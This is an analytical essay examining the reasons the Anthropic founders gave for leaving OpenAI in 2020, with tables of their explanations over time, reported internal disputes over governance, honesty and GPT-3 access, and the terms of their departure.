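This is the founders' best explanation of why people who thought time was short would leave the laboratory with the best models. If you don't trust your employer, thinking time is short is a reason to leave, because each improvement you make gives more power to someone you think will misuse it. Urgency and distrust would then have strengthened each other as reasons to leave. But Amodei didn't put it in terms of timetables, or say that his expectations about AGI had changed in 2020.

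He also gave a new reason for building GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. He said his team had wanted to test reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The technique had not worked well on the much smaller GPT-1. His explanation is probably partly true, since he had helped invent the technique. But the 2020 GPT-3 paper presented the model as a test of what scaling alone could do, and OpenAI did not train that model on human feedback.

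In the same interview, Amodei said he was warning the public more loudly because powerful AI was getting closer. He also described his father, who died in 2006 of a disease whose cure rate then rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years. He learned from this how much harm a short delay in science can do, and it led him first into biology and later into AI. He did not give either kind of urgency as a reason for leaving OpenAI.

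Dario Amodei gave his bluntest explanation in June 2026, in Emily Chang's interview for Bloomberg, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it was hard to go on at OpenAI because he felt that people there were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed, and he spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior".

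This nearly answers what would have happened if the founders had trusted OpenAI's leaders. He said that a disagreement about safety alone would not have made him resign. But he was speaking five and a half years later about a competitor, and he named no incident or date.

The table sets the explanations side by side.

| Date | Source | Reason for leaving | Reason for building large models | Anything about timing |
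|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Amodei's memo, described by Hagey and Jin | OpenAI is a market company, and the ideal is 75% public good | None reported | None reported |
| December 2020 | OpenAI's notice | A project with less product work and more research | None | None |
| 2021 | Amodei's founding document, described by Long Yue | None reported | None reported | AGI would cost about $10 billion, with no date reported |
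| May 2021 | Anthropic's first funding announcement | None | To make large systems steerable, interpretable and robust | Research comes first "in the immediate term" |
| March 2022 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Future of Life Institute | They wanted an organisation wholly devoted to scaling plus safety | Safety problems change with a model's size | Suitable models had existed for only a couple of years |
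| March 2023 | Anthropic's *Core Views* | Safety research needs an institution that prioritises it | Important problems and methods appear only in large models | Very large effects are possible within a decade |
| July 2023 | Dario Amodei, Fortune | Shared beliefs and mutual trust | More computing power keeps improving models | Nothing about the date of leaving |
| November 2024 | Dario Amodei, Lex Fridman Podcast | A different vision, which is better carried out than argued over | A successful company can lead others to copy its practices | Nothing about the date of leaving |
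| December 2024 | The co-founders, sozai.app | Long collaboration and a shared vision | Scaling and safety research are closely connected | None in the summary |
| July 2025 | Dario Amodei, The Singju Post | The leaders were not sincere and controlled the key decisions | Safety techniques did not work on small models | He came to distrust them "over the years" |
| June 2026 | Dario Amodei, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* | Distrust and dishonesty, since safety disagreements alone were not enough | To give an example of responsible deployment | Nothing about the date of leaving |

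Most of this testimony comes from Dario Amodei. Daniela Amodei has said less about the split, and the other five founders have said even less, so a change in "the founders' reasons" is largely a change in what Dario has been willing to say.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

*Core Views* contains the fullest argument for building large models. Anthropic starts from the claims that AI may soon transform society and that nobody knows how to make very powerful systems behave well. It holds that safety researchers learn mainly from experiments, because people who only theorise may focus on problems that never arise and miss ones that do. The experiments have to include large models, since these differ in kind from small ones. The work therefore needs an institution that can handle large models and puts safety first. Anthropic calls this a major reason it exists.

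The company gives four more specific reasons for using frontier models (those among the most capable of their time). The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. These include debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using a written list of principles and learns from the criticism. Researchers also need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence.

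Some of these are reasons for using a large model, but not necessarily a frontier one. In 2022, Amodei said that a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the sum right 70 or 80% of the time. Studying how this ability appears requires the bigger model. In 2020 that meant something close to GPT-3, then the most capable language model in the world. By March 2022, the experiment no longer required a frontier model. According to Amodei, DeepMind and Google had models of this kind, as did groups in China, South Korea and Israel, and it seemed that "everyone has one".

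The same is true of debate and Constitutional AI. Once models are good enough for a method to work, researchers can study it on models of that size for years while others advance the frontier. The main reason to work at the frontier itself is to study dangers that only near-human systems would show. That reason is much weaker if such systems are decades away rather than close, so this part of the argument depends on the forecast of rapid progress.

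Much safety research doesn't need large models. Anthropic reported in the same essay that its interpretability team had made discoveries in small language models. It also planned to study dangerous traits, such as deception, by training them into models too weak to do harm. Amodei said in 2022 that universities could do some interpretability work with little or no access to large models. The argument therefore supports having some frontier work in the field, and perhaps in every serious safety laboratory, but it doesn't show that most safety researchers need it.

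Needing access to a large model also doesn't mean having to build one. The founders had such access at OpenAI. A research institute might get it by agreement with a developer, though an outsider who can only send questions to a model can't look inside it or change how it is trained. The requirement that the institution should "prioritize safety" is what rules out OpenAI in the argument. Anthropic does not explain in the essay why OpenAI failed to meet it, so the explanation has to come from Amodei's later remarks about sincerity.

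### What the argument permits, and how soon

Under this argument, a company may train models near the frontier. Dario Amodei told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that Anthropic needed models "reasonably close to state of the art" but should not race ahead or try to build models much bigger than everybody else's. Daniela Amodei also said they had made Anthropic a public benefit corporation so that shareholders could not sue if the company kept an unsafe model off the market. In *Core Views*, Anthropic gave the first version of Claude as an example of this restraint. It had trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

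If the leading companies spend ten times more on their models, a laboratory that wants to stay "reasonably close" has to spend far more too, and it will probably have to earn the money by selling its own models. Anthropic admitted that this was a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid hastening dangerous technology in the name of safety, but it feared that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on outdated systems.

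Anthropic did give a reason to stop. If safety proves essentially unsolvable, it wrote, people must not build very advanced AI, and the company's task would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. But it conceded that such a world might look reassuring until very powerful systems exist. A company relying on this evidence might therefore get it only after years of helping to bring such systems closer.

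Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive for a related reason. He objected that it did not discuss incentives, although founders, investors and employees would all be under heavy pressure to accelerate. He also objected that it did not explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. His first objection is sound. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of acceleration and promised to publish commitments soon, but it gave readers little reason to believe that it would resist the pressure when billions of dollars were at stake.

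The essay's argument doesn't require anyone to start at once, either. If the founders had expected in 2021 that AI would become dangerous in ten years, waiting a year would have used up a tenth of the time available for research. If they had expected three years, it would have used up a third. But the essay's forecast, of large effects perhaps within a decade, is too imprecise to explain starting in one particular winter. Nor did Anthropic claim in the essay that a newcomer would soon be unable to afford to compete. It noted that training a leading model still cost far less than a project such as the Hubble Space Telescope.

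Anthropic argued that a safety-minded organisation must also learn how to put research results into real systems quickly. A new company takes time to gain that experience, which is one practical reason to start early. Even so, the first version of Claude came more than a year after the founders resigned, which would have been a significant delay for people who cared only about losing no time on safety research.

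### The race to the top

The argument from research explains why a laboratory might want large models, but not why it should be a commercial success. The founders justified commercial success with an idea they call the "race to the top", in which a company competes by adopting good practices and its rivals copy them.

In 2022, Amodei said Anthropic should set a good example and encourage others to do so. He gave a fuller version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. When a company adopts a safety practice that appeals to customers, the public and prospective employees, he said, its rivals copy the practice because they see they are losing customers or staff. The first company then has to find a new advantage, which keeps the process going. Amodei said it doesn't matter who wins, because the whole industry ends up behaving better. He called Anthropic a "clean experiment" in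 this sense, and thought that rivals respond to a successful competitor more readily than bosses respond to an employee who argues with them.

His main example is the responsible scaling policy, a public commitment to apply stricter safeguards as models become more capable. He told Kantrowitz that Anthropic was the first to publish one. He said he learned in the following months that people at other companies had been trying to introduce similar policies, and that Anthropic's example had given them a way to persuade their leaders. His account is plausible, though it gives credit to his own company. It also suggests that rivals were already partly moving in that direction, so Anthropic may have sped up the change without being its only cause.

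By 2026 the race to the top had become, in his account, partly a way to pressure competitors he did not trust. He told Chang that there was a carrot and a stick. Laboratories that respect each other, such as his and Google DeepMind, are inspired by each other's work. Others, he said, do the right thing only because they would look bad otherwise, so the trustworthy companies should set standards and leave the rest little choice but to follow.

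This rationale requires much more of a laboratory than the one in *Core Views*. A laboratory can study safety on a little-known model, but to influence its rivals through the market it needs customers, prestige and a model good enough to worry them. Amodei acknowledged to Kantrowitz that it helps to be "a powerful commercial competitor". The idea therefore fits the company Anthropic became better than the laboratory of 50 people he imagined in 2021. The accounts of his memo and founding document don't mention it, so he may well have worked it out after the founding.

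It also explains little about the timing. The founders haven't said that they left in 2020 to set an example before the industry settled into its habits, though one could argue that a safety-minded company should enter early because its example would be more powerful then.

### Why the emphasis moved

Since leaving OpenAI in 2020, the founders have explained their decision differently, partly because interviewers asked them different questions. In 2022 the host asked the siblings why they had formed Anthropic, and they talked about research. When Chang asked Amodei in 2026 what had "really happened" at OpenAI, he talked about people. These answers are compatible, because people may leave a company for one reason and choose their next project for another.

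He was also bound by the reported promise not to disparage OpenAI in public. This would explain why the early statements are so bland, and why in 2024 he raised dishonesty only as a hypothetical. It doesn't explain why he felt free to speak in 2025. Perhaps the promise had expired, or he no longer cared about it.

His reported private remarks support the idea that he was holding back. Long Yue writes that he called Altman and OpenAI "evil" on Anthropic's internal messaging system. During the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman, a public relations executive asked him to delete the message in case it leaked. So he already had a very low opinion of OpenAI's leaders a year before he told Fridman that such questions were uninteresting. Long Yue also reports that he had begun keeping a record, while still at OpenAI, of occasions when he thought Altman had misled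 him. If so, he distrusted Altman before the split and only later spoke more openly about it.

Competition gave Amodei more to gain in 2026 than in 2021 from saying that the founders left OpenAI to get away from dishonest people. In 2021 Anthropic was a small laboratory that said it would concentrate on research. By 2026 it was competing with OpenAI for customers, and both companies were preparing to go public. Hagey and Jin report that Anthropic had an internal strategy of branding itself as the "healthy alternative", and that it ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot. Amodei's account suits that strategy well, though this doesn't make it untrue.

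Amodei may also remember the founding as more orderly than it was. He told Chang that the founders had thought about which business model would suit their values, and preferred selling to businesses because consumer products tend to encourage addiction. But in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), he recalled of the company's beginnings, "We didn't have any idea about how we would make money." Both can be true if they chose the business model a year or two later. Still, anyone who heard only the 2026 account would think the founders started with a much clearer plan than they did. The same caution applies to his neat distinction between disagreements he could live with and a distrust he could not.

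## What was the quarrel inside OpenAI about?

For years before the split, OpenAI's leaders quarrelled about how the company should raise money, who was in charge, whether Altman was telling the truth, and who deserved credit for the company's successes. Few of the known incidents had much to do with how fast AI was advancing. The main exception is a 2020 dispute over who should get early access to GPT-3, where the governance and urgency accounts come closest to overlapping.

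### Where the story comes from

Karen Hao published the first of the three fullest reconstructions of the quarrel. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she calls the departure "The Divorce", as the founders did, and treats it mainly as a dispute about the risk of catastrophe. She writes that Amodei faulted Altman for a lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and for seeming to tell people whatever would win their agreement, so that they found out too late that he had misled them.

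Hagey and Jin's account followed in March 2026. They interviewed staff of both companies and people close to the leaders, but they don't name their source for any particular incident. They describe the private reactions of both Amodei and Brockman, so they probably heard from people close to each man. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*, Hagey, who is Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence that safety mattered in the split, but also found personal slights and power struggles.

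Roose's article in *The Atlantic* appeared on 29 September 2026 and comes from the research for his book *The AGI Chronicles*. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) explains in *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) that he obtained internal emails and chat records in addition to his interviews. QbitAI and Long Yue both summarised the article, and their summaries agree on the main events but not on every detail. For example, Long Yue attributes a remark about Anthropic's growth being a "catastrophe" of success to Daniela Amodei, while QbitAI attributes it to Jack Clark.

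Nearly everyone who talked about the quarrel had something to gain. Anthropic's staff benefit if people believe they left a dishonest company on principle, and OpenAI's staff benefit if people believe the Amodeis wanted power and used safety as an excuse. By March 2026 the two companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei had called OpenAI "mendacious" in an internal message. The promise not to disparage each other in public may have encouraged people on both sides to speak anonymously.

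The three reconstructions probably share some sources too, since only a few people witnessed most of these incidents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Documents from the time are better evidence. They include an email Amodei sent in December 2017, one Altman sent to the board in November 2019, and the executives' reviews of each other in March 2020. Amodei's notes on the times he thought Altman had misled him also date from those years, but such a list is unlikely to include the times Altman was honest.

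### The mission and the "countries plan"

The earliest reported disagreement came before Amodei joined OpenAI. In early 2016 he lived in a group house in San Francisco with Daniela and her fiancé, Karnofsky, who had founded a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. Brockman, who knew Daniela from Stripe, often visited. One day, Hagey and Jin write, Brockman argued that if AI would change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest forecasts. Amodei thought the government should hear first about sensitive subjects such as the pace of AI development.

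Brockman concluded that the two men did not want the public to know what was happening at the frontier. Years later, he saw the conversation as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. That is his own interpretation, formed after the companies had become rivals. But the conversation does show that both sides already expected AI to transform ordinary life and disagreed about whom to warn.

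A much more serious dispute followed in autumn 2017, when Musk was withdrawing from OpenAI and the laboratory needed money. An ethics and policy adviser hired by Amodei gave the leaders a presentation proposing that OpenAI coordinate the AI companies, then bring in the US government, and eventually help to create an international system for managing advanced AI. According to Hagey and Jin, Brockman saw this as a way to raise funds by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), so as not to destabilise the world order.

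Five people told Roose about the plan. According to Long Yue's summary of Roose's reporting, Brockman and Sutskever devised it together as an auction in which major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that AGI would matter so much to national security that governments would eventually take it from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell the rights first and use the money to build it. QbitAI adds that the leaders had first considered an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits.

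Amodei objected in an email to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017. According to Long Yue's summary, Amodei argued that the plan would intensify an arms race instead of calming it, might lead to human rights abuses, and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. Hagey and Jin report that he considered selling AGI to powers such as Russia and China "tantamount to treason".

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told *The Atlantic* that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. OpenAI also told *The New Yorker*, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against*, that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. But *The New Yorker* had reviewed documents from the time and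 reported that the plan was real. Clark told the magazine that the idea was to create "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each country would pay because it feared what would happen if only its rivals did. Clark now works for a competitor, but as OpenAI's policy director he was well placed to know.

The two sides may partly be arguing about words. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) describes a plan for access to future AGI, and a company can sell access to a system without selling the system. OpenAI's denial could therefore be literally true even if its leaders discussed an auction. It's also unclear how long they took the idea seriously. Hagey and Jin write that it circulated briefly, but Long Yue's summary says OpenAI shelved it only when Microsoft became involved. That would have been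 more than a year later. The shorter period is more likely, since OpenAI's own account agrees with Hagey and Jin on this point.

### Who was in charge

Amodei's distrust of Brockman and Sutskever as managers also goes back to 2017. Universe, an early OpenAI training ground for AI agents, was going badly, and Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever to make a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei watched colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel.

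When Musk left in early 2018, Altman took over as leader. He and Amodei agreed that the staff had lost confidence in Brockman and Sutskever because of the layoffs. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that neither of them would be in charge, and Altman promised. Then, in a meeting about who reported to whom, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

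Amodei had good reason to feel misled, although the two promises don't strictly contradict each other. Two colleagues who can dismiss a chief executive don't necessarily run the company from day to day, but he is likely to listen to them, and Amodei had stayed on the understanding that they would have less power. Brockman has since described the arrangement as an informal offer that Altman made on his own initiative.

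The next fight was over language models. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for OpenAI's GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Hagey and Jin don't date the dispute exactly, but it was probably in 2018. Amodei, the research director, wanted to keep Brockman well away from the project. Daniela, who led it with Radford, told Brockman he could not work on it. Brockman appealed to Altman, who asked her whether they could find a way to include him. She offered to step down rather than let him in. Altman asked her to stay and said he would find another solution.

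At a later staff meeting, Amodei listed his reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified, feeling that the executives were using his preferences in their own struggle. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

The Amodeis won that dispute, so it is hard to portray them simply as a powerless minority. Hagey and Jin report no safety reason for keeping Brockman out. There may have been one, because people who believed in scaling would have thought language models might become very powerful and cared who controlled them. But a senior engineer with a reputation for being difficult to work with could cause the same quarrel on an important project at any technology company.

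### Altman's honesty

The most important charge of dishonesty concerns Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In the merge-and-assist clause of its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. For example, if DeepMind were about to build safe AGI and OpenAI were six months behind, OpenAI would offer DeepMind its people and computers instead of rushing to catch up.

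OpenAI's most practical way to keep this promise would probably be to let the other project acquire it. A Microsoft veto over such a sale would have made the promise nearly worthless. Amodei insisted during the negotiations that Microsoft not have one.

The summaries of Roose's article differ over what happened next. According to Long Yue, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused the term. Amodei was convinced that Altman had given it up to get the deal done, or had never raised it, and then lied to him. According to QbitAI, Altman agreed to handle it, but did not get the term into the contract and let Amodei believe he had discussed it with Microsoft. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute.

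In both versions, Amodei didn't get the protection he wanted, but they differ on what Altman told him. Altman would have been dishonest if he never asked Microsoft for the term and then blamed Microsoft for its absence, but not if he asked and was refused. Neither summary includes Microsoft's recollection, which might settle the question. The complaint was not invented for the publicity battles of 2026, since Hao had listed Altman's lack of transparency over the same deal a year earlier. It is also compatible with Amodei's later denial that the deal itself drove him out, since it concerns one term and how Altman handled it.

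The second charge dates from 2020, when OpenAI was testing GPT-3 privately with selected outside users. Amodei worried about misuse and asked Altman for the list of approved customers. Altman sent him a list, but Amodei later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned.

Long Yue describes both lists as approved. In QbitAI's version, Amodei suspected that management had added customers without the usual review to bring in business. If the longer list had also gone through the review, he could complain only that Altman had failed to tell him. If it hadn't, someone had bypassed a safety procedure. The explanation could also be innocent, since a list of testers may grow considerably within a few weeks. Neither summary includes a reply from Altman on this point.

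The third incident raised doubts about Altman's honesty. Hagey and Jin write that in early 2020 Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of conspiring against him by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. When they denied it, Altman said another senior executive had told him. Daniela fetched this executive, who had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

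In Altman's later, milder version, he accused the siblings only of political behaviour. His suspicion wasn't absurd, because Daniela's husband sat on the board, which gave the Amodeis more direct access to a director than most employees had. But if Hagey and Jin's version is right, Altman named a source who didn't support him, and within minutes denied having named that source. That would explain why the Amodeis stopped believing him about matters they couldn't check as easily.

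### Credit and promotion

Other grievances were about status. In 2018 Brockman asked Amodei to check a fact on a slide for an important meeting. When Amodei asked who the slides were for, he learned that Brockman and Altman were going to see former president Barack Obama, and he was angry that they had left him out. He was also annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast, because he thought he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. He told people that Altman played down Amodei's role in the company.

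Altman tried to repair this in November 2019, after Amodei asked to become vice president of research. According to Hagey and Jin, Altman told the board by email that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had promised not to disparage colleagues' projects that he didn't believe in.

The email is good evidence for both sides of the quarrel. Amodei had to negotiate for equal publicity, so he probably felt that he wasn't getting it, and Altman evidently took the complaint seriously. But Altman is unlikely to have asked for the promise about other people's projects unless Amodei had a habit of disparaging them.

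By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of each other. Brockman wrote a long one of Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power by creating bureaucratic processes to get her way. He showed it beforehand to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela wrote a long point-by-point rebuttal. The argument became so heated that Brockman at one point offered to withdraw his review.

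Hagey and Jin don't specify which processes Brockman meant. If Daniela had been introducing safety checks, his complaint was partly about how cautious OpenAI should be, but if she had been adding ordinary paperwork, it was about her management style.

### The case against the Amodeis

Many of these stories are told from Amodei's point of view, but Roose also spoke to former colleagues who found him hard to work with. One recalled that he often declared that OpenAI must do something because it was morally right. In Long Yue's summary, this colleague complained that appealing to safety became a shortcut to winning any argument, which annoyed people outside the safety team. Anyone who disagreed could seem not to care whether AI harmed people.

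By 2020 the siblings had their own circle, with private Slack channels and a vocabulary that other staff found hard to follow. Hagey and Jin write that colleagues called Amodei's group "the pandas". QbitAI reports that Daniela repeatedly clashed with Brockman and Murati over safety, and that some managers suspected Amodei of using the issue to gain control over decisions. Long Yue reports that OpenAI staff still privately describe the siblings as hungry for power and eager to display their virtue.

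These critics had reason to resent people who left to build a rival, but their account fits several incidents that Hagey and Jin describe. Amodei tried to decide who could work on which project, and he cared about his rank. Yet people can want power because they think others will misuse it, and colleagues can't easily distinguish this from ordinary ambition. Altman's motives are hard to judge for the same reason, since he could also say he needed freedom to act to carry out OpenAI's mission. Hao similarly criticizes both the camp that feared AI and the one that wanted to speed it up, arguing that each claimed the moral authority to keep AI development under its own control.

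### Safety, power and speed

The incidents are easier to judge separately than as one long quarrel, so the table groups them by what people were arguing about, as far as the reporting shows.

| Incident | Date | Safety | Power or personality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell about AI's progress | Early 2016 | Yes | Little | Yes, how far to publicise the pace |
| Layoffs | 2017 | No | Yes | No |
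| Countries plan | Late 2017 | Yes | Little | Yes, a possible race between states |
| Promises about who was in charge | Early 2018 | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| Brockman and the language project | Probably 2018 | None reported | Yes | No |
| Publicity and promotion | 2018–19 | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft and merge-and-assist | 2019 | Yes | Partly | Yes, a possible race between laboratories |
| Accusation of plotting | Early 2020 | No | Yes | No |
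| Peer reviews | March 2020 | Possibly | Yes | Possibly, if the processes delayed releases |
| Early access to GPT-3 | 2020 | Yes | Partly | Yes, how soon to release it and to whom |

The disputes over the countries plan and the Microsoft clause were about safety, unlike most of the personal fights, and were the most serious disputes about OpenAI's purpose. Someone could object to either on principle without disliking Altman or Brockman. The personal fights may still have affected how Amodei judged these disputes. After the conflicting promises of 2018, he had less reason to give Altman the benefit of the doubt when the clause went missing in 2019.

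None of the reporters describes Amodei arguing with Altman or Brockman about how many years remained before AGI. The closest thing to such an argument concerns the merge-and-assist clause, which the charter says might apply if another project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A Microsoft veto could do practical harm only if AGI might arrive before the contract expired. By putting so much effort into the clause, Amodei showed that he thought this was possible, though he could have wanted protection against it even if he thought it unlikely.

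The countries plan also shows that both sides expected AGI to be powerful, though they disagreed about what a small laboratory should do with it. Brockman and Sutskever reportedly argued for an auction on the grounds that AGI would become so powerful that governments would seize it. Amodei's objection also assumed that AGI would be powerful, since states would hardly start an arms race over a weak technology.

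### The dispute over releasing GPT-3

Commercial release is harder to separate from speed. According to QbitAI, Altman wanted more people to have access to the models soon, while Amodei's group kept asking who would stop a release if something went wrong. One example was the customer lists, and another was Altman's 2020 proposal to let the rapper Kanye West try GPT-3 during the private test. West had recently posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award. Clark thought giving him access to an experimental model was too risky and stopped the plan.

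This story is often cited as an example of recklessness at OpenAI, but it also shows that the company's safeguards could work, because an executive objected and Altman's idea went no further. Clark later left with Amodei, so the outcome evidently didn't reassure him enough to stay. West posted the video in September 2020, which would put the incident only about three months before the resignations.

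Hao describes Amodei's view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption", which means building more capable models quickly but putting them into use slowly. He did not object to selling access to GPT-3 as such. Someone with this view could train the world's largest language model and still want to check every customer.

It is hard to develop models quickly while keeping adoption slow unless somebody is willing to pay for research without quick returns. This put OpenAI in an uncomfortable position, because it needed customers and investors to pay for the next model. If it released GPT-3 slowly, it would earn less and have less to show Microsoft. A wide release would teach it more about how people used the model and might help it raise money faster, but would give its safety staff less time to find problems first.

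A person could worry about GPT-3's customers without expecting AGI soon. The model could already produce convincing spam and misleading articles in large quantities, so a company would have reason to ask who will use it even if the technology never improved. On this reading, the dispute was over whether OpenAI followed its own rules and who could enforce them, as the governance account holds.

The same dispute is much more serious to someone who expects rapid progress. GPT-3 could do only limited damage, but the rules OpenAI adopted for it might also apply to GPT-4 and later models. If managers could add customers without telling the head of research in 2020, they might do the same when a model could help someone build a weapon. QbitAI reports that Amodei had already written to colleagues in 2019 that OpenAI's progress on safety might be only temporary and that commercial pressure was likely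 to override it.

He was therefore worried about a trend as well as a particular list. Commercial pressure was likely to grow as each model cost more to train, and the potential harm would grow as the models improved. Someone who expected both soon had reason to doubt that he could wait to settle who had the final say. The dispute over GPT-3 was also the only major safety grievance that first arose in 2020. By then the countries plan was almost three years old and the argument over the Microsoft contract about a year old.

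## Why late 2020, and not a year earlier or later?

When the seven founders resigned in December 2020, the idea of starting a company was at least a year old. Its history makes it possible to test the urgency and governance accounts against the date of the departure as well as the founders' general beliefs. It also suggests a third explanation, that they left as soon as they could.

### The alternatives in 2019

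By 2019 Amodei was so discouraged that he considered leaving OpenAI for DeepMind. According to Long Yue's summary of Roose's reporting, Kaplan asked Amodei why he didn't instead take everyone who cared about safety and start a company. In QbitAI's version, Kaplan suggested that Amodei might as well run his own laboratory, since he would be uneasy wherever he went.

This conversation took place before OpenAI published the scaling-laws paper or GPT-3, so neither publication gave the founders the idea. But Kaplan led the research for that paper, and Amodei has said he first saw the scaling results in 2019, so both may already have known much of what the rest of the field learned in 2020. Neither summary gives the month of the conversation, so it's impossible to tell whether the results prompted it.

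Amodei stayed, and in November 2019 he got the promotion he had asked for, to vice president of research, in what Hagey and Jin call a short-lived "truce". Someone who thought a year's delay would be disastrous would hardly have spent that year in a more senior job at a laboratory he distrusted, unless he hoped to change it from within. The promotion may have given him that hope, though this is an inference.

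### The "BATNA" channel

Amodei assembled his team in 2020. Long Yue dates this only to the year GPT-3 was released. Hagey and Jin write that a group formed around him toward the end of the year, when OpenAI was meeting by video because of the pandemic. Both accounts can be right if he approached colleagues individually before they began to plan together.

The seven used a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", which means what a negotiator will do if the talks fail. For Amodei's group, the alternative was a new company. QbitAI reports that they discussed which researchers to take with them, where to find money, how many AI chips (GPUs) they would need, and what to call the company.

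Secrecy was normal in Amodei's part of OpenAI. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of Weinberg and colleagues' article, reports that he made many of his team's Slack channels and much of its code private while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research. He also wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies.

The channel's name suggests that the group had not completely given up on OpenAI, since people who have firmly decided to leave don't need an alternative to an agreement. But the group was also choosing a name for its company, so its plans to leave were already well advanced.

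### The conditions for staying

Reporters have described two sets of conditions that Amodei gave Altman. According to Long Yue, Amodei's list included a veto for the safety team over new product releases. QbitAI calls the veto the most important of his final conditions and adds that Amodei would have led the team himself. Hagey and Jin describe a different conversation, in which Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

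These may be different stages of the same negotiation. Together, the conditions would have made Amodei almost independent of Altman. A year earlier he had agreed to report to Altman, but now he wanted to be able to stop any new product and answer only to the board, which included his brother-in-law, Karnofsky. Brockman, the board's chairman in 2019, was also a member, so it's hard to see how Amodei could have reported to the board and avoided working with him unless one of them gave something up.

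OpenAI refused the veto. Long Yue reports that Amodei had expected this and had hoped the demand would push Altman into a compromise. Neither summary mentions a counter-offer. Altman's reasons can only be inferred, but the conditions were difficult for any chief executive to accept, because Altman would have remained responsible for raising money while someone outside his control decided which products the company could sell.

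### The "divorce"

When it was clear that Altman would not agree, the group hired lawyers to negotiate the terms of what its members called "the divorce". The terms allowed a few weeks of recruiting, banned poaching for a year, and barred each side from disparaging the other. They also let the group take some internal research documents.

These were generous terms for people about to start a rival company. Neither summary explains why OpenAI agreed to them. It may have thought that a small research laboratory would do it little harm, or it may have wanted to avoid a long public fight. The seven could not announce their departure on good terms until the lawyers had finished, so the December date probably had more to do with the length of the negotiations than with any forecast about AI.

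Altman opened an all-staff video meeting with the usual research updates and at the end handed over to Amodei, who calmly said that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. The chat filled with shocked emojis. People asked who would train GPT-4 and who their new managers would be. Clark typed "I love you all", and then the screens of all seven went black. OpenAI had removed them from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack accounts, and locked their laptops remotely.

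A few hours later the seven met on another video call and raised their glasses. They had no computers, GPUs or data. They wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, but someone else had already registered the web address. QbitAI explains that the name came from a fable at the start of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which sparrows go looking for an owl to help them before working out how to control it. According to Singh, the company held some of its earliest meetings in Daniela Amodei's backyard in San Francisco.

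### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Historians and political scientists can't rerun an event to find its cause, but they can ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given explanation were right, and how likely if it were wrong. Two useful tests are the hoop test and the smoking-gun test.

A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Suppose the police suspect a woman of a burglary in Leeds. Learning that she was in Lisbon that night would clear her, but learning that she was in Leeds would do little to show her guilt, because hundreds of thousands of other people were there too.

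A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very surprising under any other explanation. If the police find the stolen necklace in the woman's coat, she is probably guilty, but she may still be guilty if they don't, because she could have sold it.

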